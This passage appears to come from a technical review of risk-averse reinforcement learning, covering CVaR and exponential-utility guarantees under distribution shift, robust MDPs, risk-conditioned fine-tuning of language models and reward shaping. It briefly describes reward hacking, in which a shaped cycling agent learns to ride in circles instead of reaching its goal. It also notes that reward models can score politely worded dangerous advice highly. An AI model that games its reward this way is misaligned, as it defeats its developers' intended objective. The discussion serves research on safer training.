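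Refitting also comes too late for a sudden change. Zarei and colleagues test their system one year at a time, each time training it on earlier data. An agent refitted this way at the start of 2020 would still trade through that March's crash with a policy trained before the pandemic. *MARS* (2025) combines several trading agents with different attitudes to risk. It was trained on data from 2016 to 2020 for a test in the falling market of 2022, and on data from 2018 to 2022 for a test in the rising market of 2024. A difference between its results in those two years could come from the market, the new training data or both. To separate these effects, a developer would have to run the old and new policies in the same market.

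Each refit also introduces new random variation from training. In Duong and Huynh's repeated runs, PPO agents with the same variance penalty and data had an average maximum drawdown of 23%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points between seeds. With that much variation, a refit could change an agent's risk substantially even if the market had not changed.

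## What risk-averse objectives guarantee when conditions shift

The trading experiments give little reason to expect a risk setting to keep an agent's exposure constant in a new market. The theoretical guarantee is more limited. A policy that scores well on CVaR or exponential utility in training will also earn at least a minimum average reward in environments that differ from the training environment by up to a certain amount. The risk setting determines that amount.

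### Caution as planning for the worst case

Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. At a tail fraction of q = 0.2, the worst fifth of outcomes is half losses and half wins, so the CVaR is 0. If the environment changes and losses become five times as frequent, wins and losses are equally likely and the expected reward is also 0. The two numbers agree because CVaR is the lowest expected reward over all distributions that make no outcome more than 1/q times as likely as in training:

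CVaR = min E′[R], over all p′ with p′(x) ≤ p(x)/q for every outcome x

Here p is the training distribution, p′ is an altered one, and E′ is the average under p′. We can see why this holds by considering an adversary who wants to lower the average as far as the limit allows. The adversary raises the probability of the worst outcome to 1/q times its original value, then does the same for the next worst, and continues until the probabilities add up to 1. The new distribution then consists of the worst fraction q of the old one, so its average is the CVaR.

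Exponential utility has a similar interpretation, but with a charge in place of a limit:

C = min { E′[R] + (1/a) · KL(p′, p) }, where KL(p′, p) = Σ p′(x) · log(p′(x)/p(x))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far p′ is from p. It is zero if they are identical and grows as p′ puts more weight on outcomes that are rare under p. The adversary can now choose any distribution but incurs a penalty for its distance from the training distribution. A larger risk setting a reduces the penalty for a given distance.

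The adversary's best choice multiplies each outcome's probability by e^(−aR) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Inserting this distribution into the formula gives the certainty equivalent C. Any other distribution gives a value higher by 1/a times its KL divergence from the best one. Jonnalagadda and colleagues use this identity in their algorithm. The same weights appear in the policy gradient for exponential utility. Granados and Pacheco show that this gradient averages over the situations the agent would meet in a pessimistic version of the environment.

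The table applies both guarantees to the example. At a = 2.2, the gamble's certainty equivalent is 0, the same as its CVaR.

| Conditions in use | Expected reward | Floor from CVaR, q = 0.2 | Floor from exponential utility, a = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% losses, as in training | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% losses | 0.6 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 50% losses | 0 | 0 | −0.23 |
| 60% losses | −0.2 | none | −0.34 |
| 90% losses | −0.8 | none | −0.80 |
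| 10% losses and 10% of a new outcome, −10 | −0.3 | none | none |

The CVaR floor stays at 0 until losses are five times as frequent as in training, and beyond that CVaR gives no guarantee. The exponential utility floor falls gradually as the shift grows. Neither floor covers the last row, because an outcome of −10 had zero probability in training, which makes both the probability ratio and the KL divergence infinite. A disaster that is possible in training but too rare to appear in any run causes the same problem in practice.

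A variance penalty also corresponds to a worst case over changed probabilities, where 1/(4λ) times the average squared relative change in probability is added to the average return. This holds only if no return is more than 1/(2λ) above the average. In the earlier coin flip with λ = 0.004, a prize of 250 reaches this limit. Above 250, raising the prize lowered the score, which cannot happen in a worst-case calculation.

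### Shifts that last for a whole run

Most agents make many decisions, and a change in the environment can affect all of them. Researchers study this with robust Markov decision processes, in which a planner knows only a set of possible rules for how the environment responds and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across that set. Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) dates active research on these models to the mid-2000s and has a chapter on their links with other models, including risk-averse ones.

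In *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, Osogami (2012) proved that two risk-averse objectives are equivalent to planning against an adversary who changes the transition probabilities. When CVaR is applied afresh at every step, the adversary can make each transition up to 1/q times as likely. When the objective is exponential utility, the adversary instead incurs a KL-divergence penalty at each step. The paper's printed formula multiplies this divergence by the risk setting, but it should divide by it. Neither result covers transitions that were impossible in training.

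*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) showed that applying CVaR to the total return gives the adversary a single budget for the whole run. The product of the factors by which it changes successive transition probabilities cannot exceed 1/q. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on this version of CVaR.

The difference is large if the agent plays the gamble from the table ten times. Applying CVaR at q = 0.2 to each play gives a total value of 0, and that floor holds even if losses become five times as frequent in every play. Applying CVaR to the total gives a higher floor of about 5.2, because several losses rarely coincide, but this floor covers much smaller shifts. Raising the chance of a single loss from 10% to 11.7% makes ten losses in a row five times as likely, which uses up the budget. The average total stays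 above 5.2 until the chance of a loss reaches about 24%, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this beyond 11.7%. A lasting change, such as a worn motor or slippery ground, can therefore exhaust a whole-run budget quickly. Exponential utility without discounting avoids this conflict because its penalties add up across plays, so the floor for ten independent plays is ten times the floor for one.

The equivalence is less simple for other risk measures. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) notes that the set of environments in the worst-case problem can depend on the policy, so two policies trained with the same setting may be protected against different changes.

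The calculated CVaR floor can also be wrong. Chow and colleagues find policies by working backwards and tracking how much of the risk budget remains. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that this decomposition can fail when the algorithm must choose a policy as well as evaluate one. According to *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), the calculated value is exact for policies that depend only on the current situation but can be wrong for policies that also depend on the remaining budget. A developer who relies on the floor should estimate the finished policy's CVaR from fresh runs.

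### Randomness and ignorance

Farhi (2025) notes in *R2L* that risk can come from chance events in an environment with known rules or from not knowing the rules. Researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose an agent wins $1 for every head in 100 flips of a coin. If the coin is fair, the winnings average $50 with a standard deviation of $5. If the coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, with equal probability, the average is still $50, but the standard deviation is about $20.50. The variance is then 421, of which 21 comes from the randomness of the flips and 400 from not knowing the coin's bias.

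If training uses only the 70% coin, the data doesn't include the variance of 400 between coins. A variance penalty estimated from that data measures only the variance of 21 within the 70% coin's winnings, and raising λ just gives that 21 more weight. With the 30% coin, average winnings fall to $30, almost nine standard deviations below the training average of $70. The penalty accounts for this risk only if the developer trains on several coins or gives the algorithm a set of plausible ones.

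*Mean-Variance Optimization in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning* (2026) gives each part of the variance its own coefficient and penalises differences between models more heavily than randomness within a model. With both coefficients at 0.01, the penalty on the unknown coin is 4.2. Raising the coefficient on differences between models to 0.05 increases the penalty to 20.2.

Han, He and Liu (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, make the same separation with two layers of risk measures. Their example is a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but doesn't know the true income distribution. The inner layer calculates that average for each plausible distribution, and the outer layer averages the results over the worst half of those distributions. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) applies a single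 risk measure to both sources of uncertainty, on the grounds that a cautious agent should avoid bad outcomes whatever their cause.

More training data reduces uncertainty only about the training environment. Han and colleagues prove that their algorithm's beliefs converge to the true training environment. The outer layer then has no uncertainty left to penalise, even though the deployment environment may differ. A developer who wants lasting protection has to keep some plausible alternative environments in the objective, however much training data accumulates.

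### Models that agree and are wrong

Another way to detect ignorance is to train several models of the environment on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. This is common in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record and cannot try new actions. As *UNIQ* (2026) describes it, the MOPO algorithm subtracts a penalty for this disagreement from each reward:

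r′ = r − λ · (spread of the models' predictions)

A related algorithm, MOReL, gives the agent a very large penalty for entering situations where the models disagree strongly. Both methods keep the agent close to situations that the data cover, where the models should be accurate.

However, the models can agree on a wrong prediction if the rules have changed. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this in a simulation where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. They trained three models to predict the next moment from camera images, then made the floor slippery partway through a run. The error in the predicted block position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor. A change in lighting, which didn't affect the physics, increased disagreement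 by 13%.

The models made almost no use of how the block moved from one frame to the next. On the training floor, the current image and the pusher's action were almost enough to predict the next image, so learning the effect of friction would have improved predictions very little. When Khan and Šiljak removed all motion from the earlier frames, prediction errors changed by at most a few percent.

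They explain the result by distinguishing covariate shift, in which an agent meets unfamiliar inputs, from concept shift, in which familiar inputs lead to different outcomes. Disagreement responds mainly to covariate shift, so penalizing it can keep an agent away from unfamiliar situations, but not from a familiar situation that has become dangerous. Prediction error was a better warning sign and doubled on the slippery floor, but it is only available after the agent has acted.

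The evidence comes from one task and three lightly trained models. Khan and Šiljak don't claim that MOPO or MOReL fail, because those algorithms use simpler descriptions of the situation than camera images.

### Robots and deliveries under new conditions

Agents may do better or worse in a new environment than their guaranteed floor suggests. In *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024) trained agents to collect items on a five-by-five grid and deliver them to a fixed cell. Agents earned 15 points for each delivery and lost one for each move. Items appeared at random, following one spatial pattern in training and eleven others in the shifted tests.

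The researchers measured how much each agent improved on a simple rule that always pursues the most profitable item. They expressed this as a share of the improvement achieved by an agent trained on the correct pattern. When conditions shifted, the risk-neutral agent achieved 20%. With exponential utility, the share rose to 53% at a = 2, then fell at stricter settings and finally collapsed. Moderate caution also improved results on the training pattern, possibly because it made learning less noisy.

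Two simpler methods were more robust. Placing at least 40% of the training items at random raised the share to 60–80%, and rewarding the agent for varying its choices raised it to 60%. Random placement requires control over the training environment, and rewarding variety lowered performance on the original pattern.

The worst-case guarantee doesn't explain the gain from exponential utility in this experiment, because the practical version of the algorithm doesn't optimise the objective that Osogami's theorem covers. Its update applies exponential utility to the agent's random choice of the next action but takes an ordinary average over the environment's random response.

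In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained a four-legged robot in simulation on flat ground, with a constraint on the CVaR of its return. They tested it in eight new settings with changes to its mechanics, contacts, sensors or terrain. The risk-aware policies had nearly twice the average and tail performance of ordinary PPO. However, a tail fraction that helps on rough ground can make the robot too slow on flat ground. Their goal was good performance, which required changing the risk setting when the terrain changed, so they trained several policies and let the robot choose among them according to the rewards it received in use.

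Risk aversion can also help when an agent receives false information about its situation. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) calculated the minimum performance that policies were guaranteed to achieve in a moon-landing simulation while an adversary altered the state by a limited amount. Risk-averse training generally led to higher guaranteed performance than risk-neutral training, particularly for larger alterations.

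### Unfamiliar partners

For an agent that works with others, a new partner is a change in the environment. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) applies exponential utility to uncertainty about what a partner will do. Each agent trains against an adversary that takes the partner's role and tries to lower the agent's reward, but receives a KL penalty for departing from the partner's actual behaviour.

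This kind of caution can make an agent do more work. In one of their examples, two agents each receive a reward of 1 if at least one of them does a task, and doing it reduces an agent's own reward by 0.4. If the partner does the task 95% of the time, an agent earns 0.95 on average by leaving the task to the partner and a certain 0.6 by doing it, so a risk-neutral agent leaves it to the partner. With a risk setting of 10, relying on the partner is worth only about 0.30, so the agent does the task itself.

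Qu and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated kitchen. In all 30 training runs, ordinary PPO produced pairs in which one agent left most of the work to the other, and performance dropped when the researchers combined agents from different runs. Risk-averse agents shared the work, scored higher and did about as well with new partners as with familiar ones. In a game of tag, risk-averse agents performed a little worse with familiar partners but much more consistently with new ones.

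The researchers also trained language models to solve school math problems by debating in pairs. When models of different sizes worked together, risk-averse training raised the share of problems that both answered correctly by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points. When the partner was a different model that had not had this training, the trained model's accuracy rose by 1.7 to 8.5 points.

In the kitchen, agents stopped relying on their partners once the risk setting passed a threshold, and values of the setting that differed by orders of magnitude all improved on ordinary PPO. The setting is therefore easy to choose for robustness, but less useful for selecting a precise degree of caution.

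### Why a floor is not a constant attitude to risk

A policy can stay above its guaranteed floor even when its choices no longer match its risk setting. Suppose the alternative to the gamble in the table is a sure loss of 0.1. At q = 0.2 the gamble has a CVaR of 0, so the agent gambles. The chance of a loss then doubles to 20%, and a frozen policy that cannot observe the change keeps gambling, although the sure loss now has the higher CVaR. The policy's average reward falls from 0.8 to 0.6, still well above the floor of 0.

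The agent's exposure and preference have both changed. The standard deviation of its reward has risen from 0.6 to 0.8, and its CVaR has fallen to −1 because the worst fifth of outcomes now consists entirely of losses. An agent that knew the new odds and still had a tail fraction of q = 0.2 would accept the sure loss of 0.1. Continuing to gamble would make sense only if q were above about 0.36.

A developer who also wants a lower bound on the average of the worst outcomes after a shift can train with a smaller q. CVaR at q = 0.04 is the lowest average return under any shift that makes no outcome more than 25 times as likely. This covers a fivefold shift followed by an average over the worst fifth of the new outcomes, since each step multiplies an outcome's weight by at most five. The policy's CVaR at 0.2 after such a shift therefore cannot be lower than its CVaR at 0.04 in training. However,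 the agent will also be much more cautious when conditions have not changed.

An agent can also be too cautious while meeting the guarantee. If the alternative is a sure gain of 0.1, an agent with q = 0.2 declines the gamble in training. If losses then disappear, a frozen policy that cannot observe the change still takes the 0.1, although the gamble would now always yield 1.

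## Policies that take the risk level as an input

Zeng and Dixit trained a separate policy for each tail fraction because their walking robot needed different fractions on rough and flat ground. A developer can instead train one risk-conditioned policy, a network that takes the risk level as an input alongside its observations. Anyone with access to that input can change the risk level after training without altering the network's parameters.

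At the start of each training episode, the algorithm draws a risk level at random and gives it to the network. After the episode, it updates the network using the objective for that level. The network therefore learns to maximise the average of many objectives. A flexible enough network doesn't have to compromise between them, because it can act differently at each level.

In the earlier choice between a sure 40 and an even chance of 100 or 0, a CVaR agent should switch to the gamble once its tail fraction q exceeds about 0.83. If training uses only the levels 0.7 and 0.9, the network learns to take the sure amount at 0.7 and to gamble at 0.9, but training does not determine where between them it switches. If it gambles at 0.8, it chooses an option with a CVaR of 37.5 over one worth 40. The loss is small because CVaR changes gradually with q.

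Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) gave an early example in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*. They trained a simulated car to turn left across traffic and to merge onto a highway, drawing a risk level between 0.01 and 1 for each episode. At lower levels, the car waited for wider gaps, took longer and collided less often. They had first tried raising the collision penalty, for example from 50 to 1,000 points, but the resulting cars often didn't attempt the manoeuvre.

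The levels in this experiment may differ from the tail fractions used in training. The algorithm estimates the mean and standard deviation of the return and calculates CVaR as if returns were normally distributed. For level α, the published formula subtracts φ(α)/Φ(α) standard deviations from the mean, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. That is the correct amount for a tail fraction of Φ(α), not α. If the software used this formula, levels from 0.01 to 1 corresponded to tail fractions from about 0.50 to 0.84, and the most cautious car was trained on the worst half of outcomes instead of the worst 1%.

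### Hedging at many degrees of risk aversion

A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The bank that sold the option loses money if the share price rises. It can hedge by buying shares, but trading costs money, so the best hedge depends on how risk-averse the bank is. Murray, Wood and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hedging*, trained one network to hedge for a range of risk-aversion levels. The network's inputs include data on the market, the bank's position, and the coefficient a of an exponential utility function, which sets the level of risk aversion.

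For each episode, they drew the risk aversion *a* between 0.0001 and 1, evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each factor of ten received a quarter of the episodes. Drawing evenly on an ordinary scale would have put 90% of episodes above 0.1, leaving few to train the network at low risk aversion.

A second network learns the certainty equivalent of each situation for every value of a. When an outcome falls short of the estimate by an amount d, the estimate drops in proportion to e^(ad) − 1, and when an outcome exceeds it by d, the estimate rises in proportion to 1 − e^(−ad). At a = 0.1, an outcome $10 below the estimate lowers it 2.7 times as much as an outcome $10 above raises it. At a = 0.001, the two changes are almost equal, and the network learns something close to an ordinary average.

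In a simulated market with randomly changing volatility, the hedge grew smoothly from nothing at the lowest values of a to almost full protection at the highest. At a = 0.1, Murray and colleagues compared the risk-conditioned network with networks trained separately for each of five strikes. It did slightly better on two strikes and slightly worse on three, and the certainty equivalents differed by at most $0.06. Both approaches beat delta hedging on all five strikes.

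They also changed the risk setting *a* in the middle of an episode. Training had kept *a* constant within each episode, so it gave the network no reason to prepare for a change. When they raised *a*, the network immediately bought a larger hedge. When they lowered it, the network mostly kept the hedge it had, because selling would have incurred trading costs. Two agents with the same current setting can therefore hold different positions if their earlier settings differed. The tests used the same market model as the training, so they don't show what effect a given value of *a* would have in a different market.

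### Risk-averse fine-tuning of language models

Developers adjust language models with a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then use a policy gradient method to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original version. Ordinary RLHF maximises the average score, so many good answers can offset a few terrible ones.

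*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) replaced the average with CVaR at a fixed level. Its algorithm starts with whole batches of answers and gradually tightens the level, as Greenberg and colleagues did to avoid blindness to success.

One test of risk-averse RLHF had GPT-2, a small early language model, continue movie reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse RLHF. Adding the instruction "generate positive sentiment" to the untrained model's prompt raised the score only to −2.60. A similar instruction helped somewhat on one of two toxicity tasks and not at all on the other. Risk-averse training did best on all three tasks, but it made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and stricter risk levels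 worsened its predictions further.

### One language model for five levels

A developer using this method has to train another model to change the risk level. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (September 2026) train one model on the tail fractions 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their objective is the CVaR of the answers' scores for each prompt, averaged over prompts and levels. An answer's score G is its reward minus the penalty for departing from the original model.

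Instead of sorting answers and discarding the best, they use another way to write CVaR:

CVaR = max over v of { v − (1/q) · E[(v − G)₊] }

Here (v − G)₊ is the amount by which an answer falls short of a threshold v, or zero if it doesn't. For the coin flip with q = 5/6, v = 50 gives 20, v = 100 gives 40 and v = 150 gives 30. The maximum, 40, is the CVaR.

The best threshold depends on the prompt and the level, so a small second network learns to predict it. Training lowers the predicted threshold if more than a fraction q of the answers score at or below it, and raises it if fewer do. For each update, the algorithm takes eight prompts, draws a level for each and samples 32 answers per prompt. With q at 0.2, about six of each prompt's 32 answers should score at or below the threshold.

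The policy update then weights each answer by v − (1/q)(v − G)₊, with a small correction for the penalty. As in the standard CVaR gradient, only answers below the threshold determine the update's average direction. At q = 0.2, each point of shortfall is multiplied by five.

Liu and colleagues compared three ways of giving the model the risk level. The first states the level in the prompt and explains, for example, that the model should improve the worst 20% of its possible answers. The other two add five small sets of corrections to the model's parameters, and a gating network converts the level into five weights that determine how much each set contributes. One of these methods corrects the output layer, which produces the probabilities of the next word, and the other corrects the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text.

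Both kinds of parameter correction worked better than the prompt, even though the prompted model was also trained. The attention version was slightly better than the output version and increased the smallest model's parameter count by only about 1%, so Liu and colleagues used it for their main tests.

### Results between the trained levels

The main results come from Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters. The table shows its scores on Safe-RLHF, a set of prompts covering 19 categories of harm. Each column gives the average score of the worst fraction q of answers, and higher scores mean less harm. The risk-conditioned model had not trained on any of these four values of q.

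| Model | q = 0.2 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told the level in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| Trained separately for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Trained for 0.1 only | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Trained for 0.9 only | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Mixture of two models trained for nearby levels | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.45 | 8.54 |

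The risk-conditioned model did almost as well as separately trained models, and the differences were far smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.2 between training runs. It clearly beat the mixture, which interpolates between the outputs of two models. The mixture rarely produces an answer that is unlikely under both models. If a strict model nearly always refuses and a loose one nearly always complies, a balanced answer with a probability of 1% under each has a probability of only about 5% in an equal mixture.

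The written instruction did help the untrained model, which scored −2.83 without it. The model's score was still low, but this is limited evidence against written instructions, because much of the trained models' lead at every risk level comes from having learned from thousands of safety scores. The model trained with the risk level in its prompt is a fairer comparison, and it also did worse than the versions with parameter corrections.

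To test whether the input changes the model's behaviour, Liu and colleagues also varied the input while always measuring the worst fifth of answers. As the input rose from 0.16 to 0.46, the score fell from 8.55 to 6.12, so the input controls how bad the worst answers are. The rise in scores from left to right isn't evidence of this, because averaging over a larger share of answers always gives a higher score, and the scores of the model trained only for 0.1 rise in the same way.

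Another of their tests, which they present as a test of model size, suggests how much the risk level input matters. They reduced the five sets of corrections to one. The gating network's weights must add up to 1, so the single weight is always 1 and the risk level has no effect. This model scored 7.34 at q = 0.2, compared with 8.54 for the full version, though it also had fewer parameters to train.

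The reason to choose a looser level is less clear. The model trained only for a risk level of 0.1 came within 0.1 points of the separately trained models in every column of the table. Liu and colleagues argue that too much caution can make answers less helpful or less varied, but their Safe-RLHF score measures only harm. Loosening helped more on the movie-review task. At q = 0.8, the risk-conditioned model scored 0.90 and the strict model 0.79, but scores on this task also varied by about 0.2 between training runs.

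Liu and colleagues repeated the Safe-RLHF test with two larger models, Pythia-2.8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At q = 0.2, the risk-conditioned version of Pythia scored 8.61, compared with 8.57 for a separately trained model. For Llama, the scores were 8.68 and 8.63. Untrained models given the risk level scored 1.03 and 1.10.

These results should carry little weight until someone explains why the scores for different models differ by nearly constant amounts. For each model size, the paper reports 20 Safe-RLHF scores for models trained at one fixed level. All 20 scores for Pythia-2.8B are exactly 0.05 higher than the corresponding scores for Pythia-70M, and all 20 for Llama are 0.11 or 0.12 higher. Separate training runs that vary by about 0.2 would be extremely unlikely to produce such constant differences.

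### The worst 20% of a model's own answers

For a setting of 0.2, Liu and colleagues sample 64 answers to a prompt, score them with the reward model and average the 13 lowest scores. These 13 are the worst 20% of the model's own answers to that prompt, according to that reward model, so all of them could be harmless for one prompt and dangerous for another. The setting therefore does not cap the share of harmful answers at 20% or keep harm below some limit.

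If users start sending more provocative prompts, the worst fifth of answers can become more harmful even though the setting stays at 0.2. If the reward model gives high scores to dangerous advice in polite language, that advice isn't in the bad tail, and a stricter setting won't reduce it.

Very rare harms are also hard to train against this way, because an answer that occurs once in 1,000 samples appears in only about 3% of training groups of 32. Sampling also considers only the most likely next words, up to a combined probability of 90%, so some unusual answers may never appear in training.

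The two methods take the tail from different sets of answers. Chaudhary and colleagues select the lowest-scoring answers from a batch with many different prompts, so most of the tail can come from difficult prompts. The objective of Liu and colleagues uses a separate tail for each prompt, including easy prompts whose worst answers are harmless. The same value of q therefore focuses training on different answers in the two methods.

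*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing a model's whole distribution of harm with that of a reference model. The basic constraint requires that the new model be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given level of harm. Developers can adjust the method's sensitivity to risk by giving more weight to some parts of the distribution. The reference model provides a fixed point of comparison, unlike a model's own worst 20% of outcomes, but the comparison still depends on how harm is scored.

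### New prompts, new scorers and the choice of level

Liu and colleagues tested interpolation between risk levels but did not test a change in the conditions of use. They trained on 80% of each data set and tested on the remaining 20%, with the same reward models in both stages. Their theoretical guarantee limits the loss at levels between the trained ones, and the limit is tighter when the trained levels are closer together, but it also assumes that the prompts and scores stay the same.

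For one check, they used a different scorer, Google's language model Gemma 4. It rated the separately trained models' answers safer than the risk-conditioned model's in 52% to 56% of Safe-RLHF comparisons. The good results therefore don't depend entirely on the original reward model. However, this check didn't test whether the setting controls the worst fifth of answers as Gemma scores them.

In another test, the model trained only on risk levels 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and then ran with the input set to 0.8. It scored 9.01, compared with 9.19 after training on all five levels. The loss is small, but models trained at very different fixed levels also score between 8.74 and 9.16 at q = 0.8, so the test could hardly have shown a large loss.

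In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) tested more varied prompts, but with fixed risk levels. They trained language models to give answers that a judge prefers to competing answers, and applied the risk measure to the variation between competitors. Their four test groups, all from the same data set, were random prompts, prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict, prompts with severe safety problems, and prompts with mild ones.

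On the worst eighth of random prompts, the best risk-averse model gave the safer and preferred answer 37% of the time, compared with 27% for a similar risk-neutral model. It also did better in the other three groups. But a stricter risk level did not reliably help. In three of the four groups, a model trained with CVaR at 0.125 did worse on the worst eighth of prompts than one trained at 0.25. With only 100 test prompts, these differences could be due to chance. Also, the tail used in training was the worst competitors for an answer, while the tail used in the test was the worst prompts.

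Even if a model responds reliably to the risk level it is given, someone has to choose that level. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that crosses a grid while wind may push it into lava. The researchers changed the wind between training and testing and tried different CVaR levels with the same learned values. The choice of level strongly affected how often the agent failed, especially in dangerous conditions, where the average level did almost as badly as the worst one. An adjustable policy would help here only if its operator or another system recognised that the wind had changed and knew which level suited the new conditions.

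Liu and colleagues do not settle how to choose the risk level for language models. They warn that a user could deliberately choose a looser level to get less cautious answers. For uses such as medical or legal advice, they recommend limiting users to a tested range of levels, recording their choices and keeping separate safety filters in place.

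## Risk penalties as a case of reward design

Developers add terms to an agent's reward for many reasons besides risk, most often to speed up learning by giving small extra rewards for progress. This practice is called reward shaping. Research on it shows which additions are harmless and why a risk penalty can't be one of them.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, a developer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point on every round trip and earns the most by never reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when their cycling agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

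Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids it:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

F is the extra reward for a step from situation s to situation s′, γ is the discount factor, and Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each situation. Suppose Φ rises by 3 with each step of progress and there is no discounting. A step forward then adds 3 points and a step back subtracts them, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it did before shaping.

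This works in general because the potentials between the start and end of a run cancel when the extra rewards are added up. Each one is added when the agent arrives in a situation and subtracted when it leaves. If the final situation has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting situation. The agent can't change that amount, so every policy's average return moves by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best in any environment. Any other form of shaping reward changes the best policy in at least some environments. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as giving the agent different initial estimates of how valuable each situation is.

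A risk penalty is supposed to change the best policy, so it can't be potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. An example of such shaping is a penalty of 5 points for opening a risky position and a bonus of 5 points for closing it. Without discounting, the two cancel over any run that ends with the position closed, so the agent would take the same risks as before. To reduce risk, a penalty has to leave a net loss of points at the end of the run, and the shaping theorem then no longer determines which policy will be best.

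The theorem still matters to a developer who combines shaping with a risk term. If every run starts in the same situation, potential-based shaping shifts every run's return by the same constant, so it doesn't change the variance of the total return or the rankings by exponential utility and CVaR. But it can change a penalty on the variance of single rewards. In the bicycle example, shaping adds 3 points to some steps and subtracts 3 from others, which makes a route with a necessary detour look more volatile even though its total is unaffected.

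### What a reward for single steps cannot express

A reward equal to the square root of the dollars won made the agent cautious in the earlier single-choice example, without any change to the training algorithm. This fails when there are several payments, because their square roots don't add up to the square root of the total. One payment of $40 earns a reward of 6.3, while ten payments of $4 earn 2 each, or 20 in all. The agent would therefore choose ten payments of $4 over a single payment of $399, which earns slightly less than 20.

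Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that changing the reward cannot solve this if rewards depend only on the current situation and action and the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two such rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, their returns can differ only by a constant and a positive scaling factor. Replacing one such reward with another therefore cannot produce the curved function of the return that risk aversion requires. This rules out exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utility.

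The proof sets a strict requirement, that the reward rank every run correctly. If the developer only needs one particular policy to score highest, and that policy always takes the same action in the same situation, some reward will achieve that. But the developer would have to know the policy in advance. Training also rarely finds the best policy, so Skalse and Abate argue that the reward should rank imperfect policies correctly too.

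The underlying difficulty is that a gamble can be worth taking for an agent that has already earned a lot and not for one that has earned little. A reward for single steps has no access to past earnings. The usual repair is to add the total so far, W, to the situation that the agent observes, and to reward each step with the change in utility:

r = U(W′) − U(W)

If U is the square root, the first $4 earns a reward of 2 and the next $4 earns 0.83. Ten $4 payments earn 6.3 in total, the same as a single $40 payment. The intermediate terms cancel as they do in the shaping theorem, but here the final term, U of the total, is the whole objective. Return capping, which rewards the agent with the change in a capped running total, applies the same construction to CVaR. If the utility applies to a discounted return, the agent also needs to observe how much time has passed.

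The variance needs one more step, because it compares each run with the average of all runs, and no single run contains that average. However, the penalised objective can be rewritten with an adjustable target c:

J − λV = max over c of E[R − λ(R − c)²]

For a fixed c, the expression in brackets depends only on one run's return, so the running total is enough. Because the best c is the policy's average return, the algorithm has to adjust c as the policy improves.

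This repair adds a weakness when conditions change, because the running total is another input that can leave the range seen in training. An agent trained on accounts that never lost more than 20% has no experience of acting after a loss of 50%, which is when a correct response matters most. Hanetho's gas-trading agents had a related problem, since their penalty depended on 60 past returns but their inputs covered only 20 past price observations and the latest position.

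### Lowering the measured variance

A risk penalty acts on measured risk, which a strategy can keep low while remaining dangerous. Suppose that on each step a strategy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 500 points and otherwise gains 1. Its average gain is about 0.5 per step, with a standard deviation of about 16. A 60-step window, the length used in the gas experiment, has a 0.999⁶⁰, or about 94%, chance of containing no loss, in which case the measured variance is zero.

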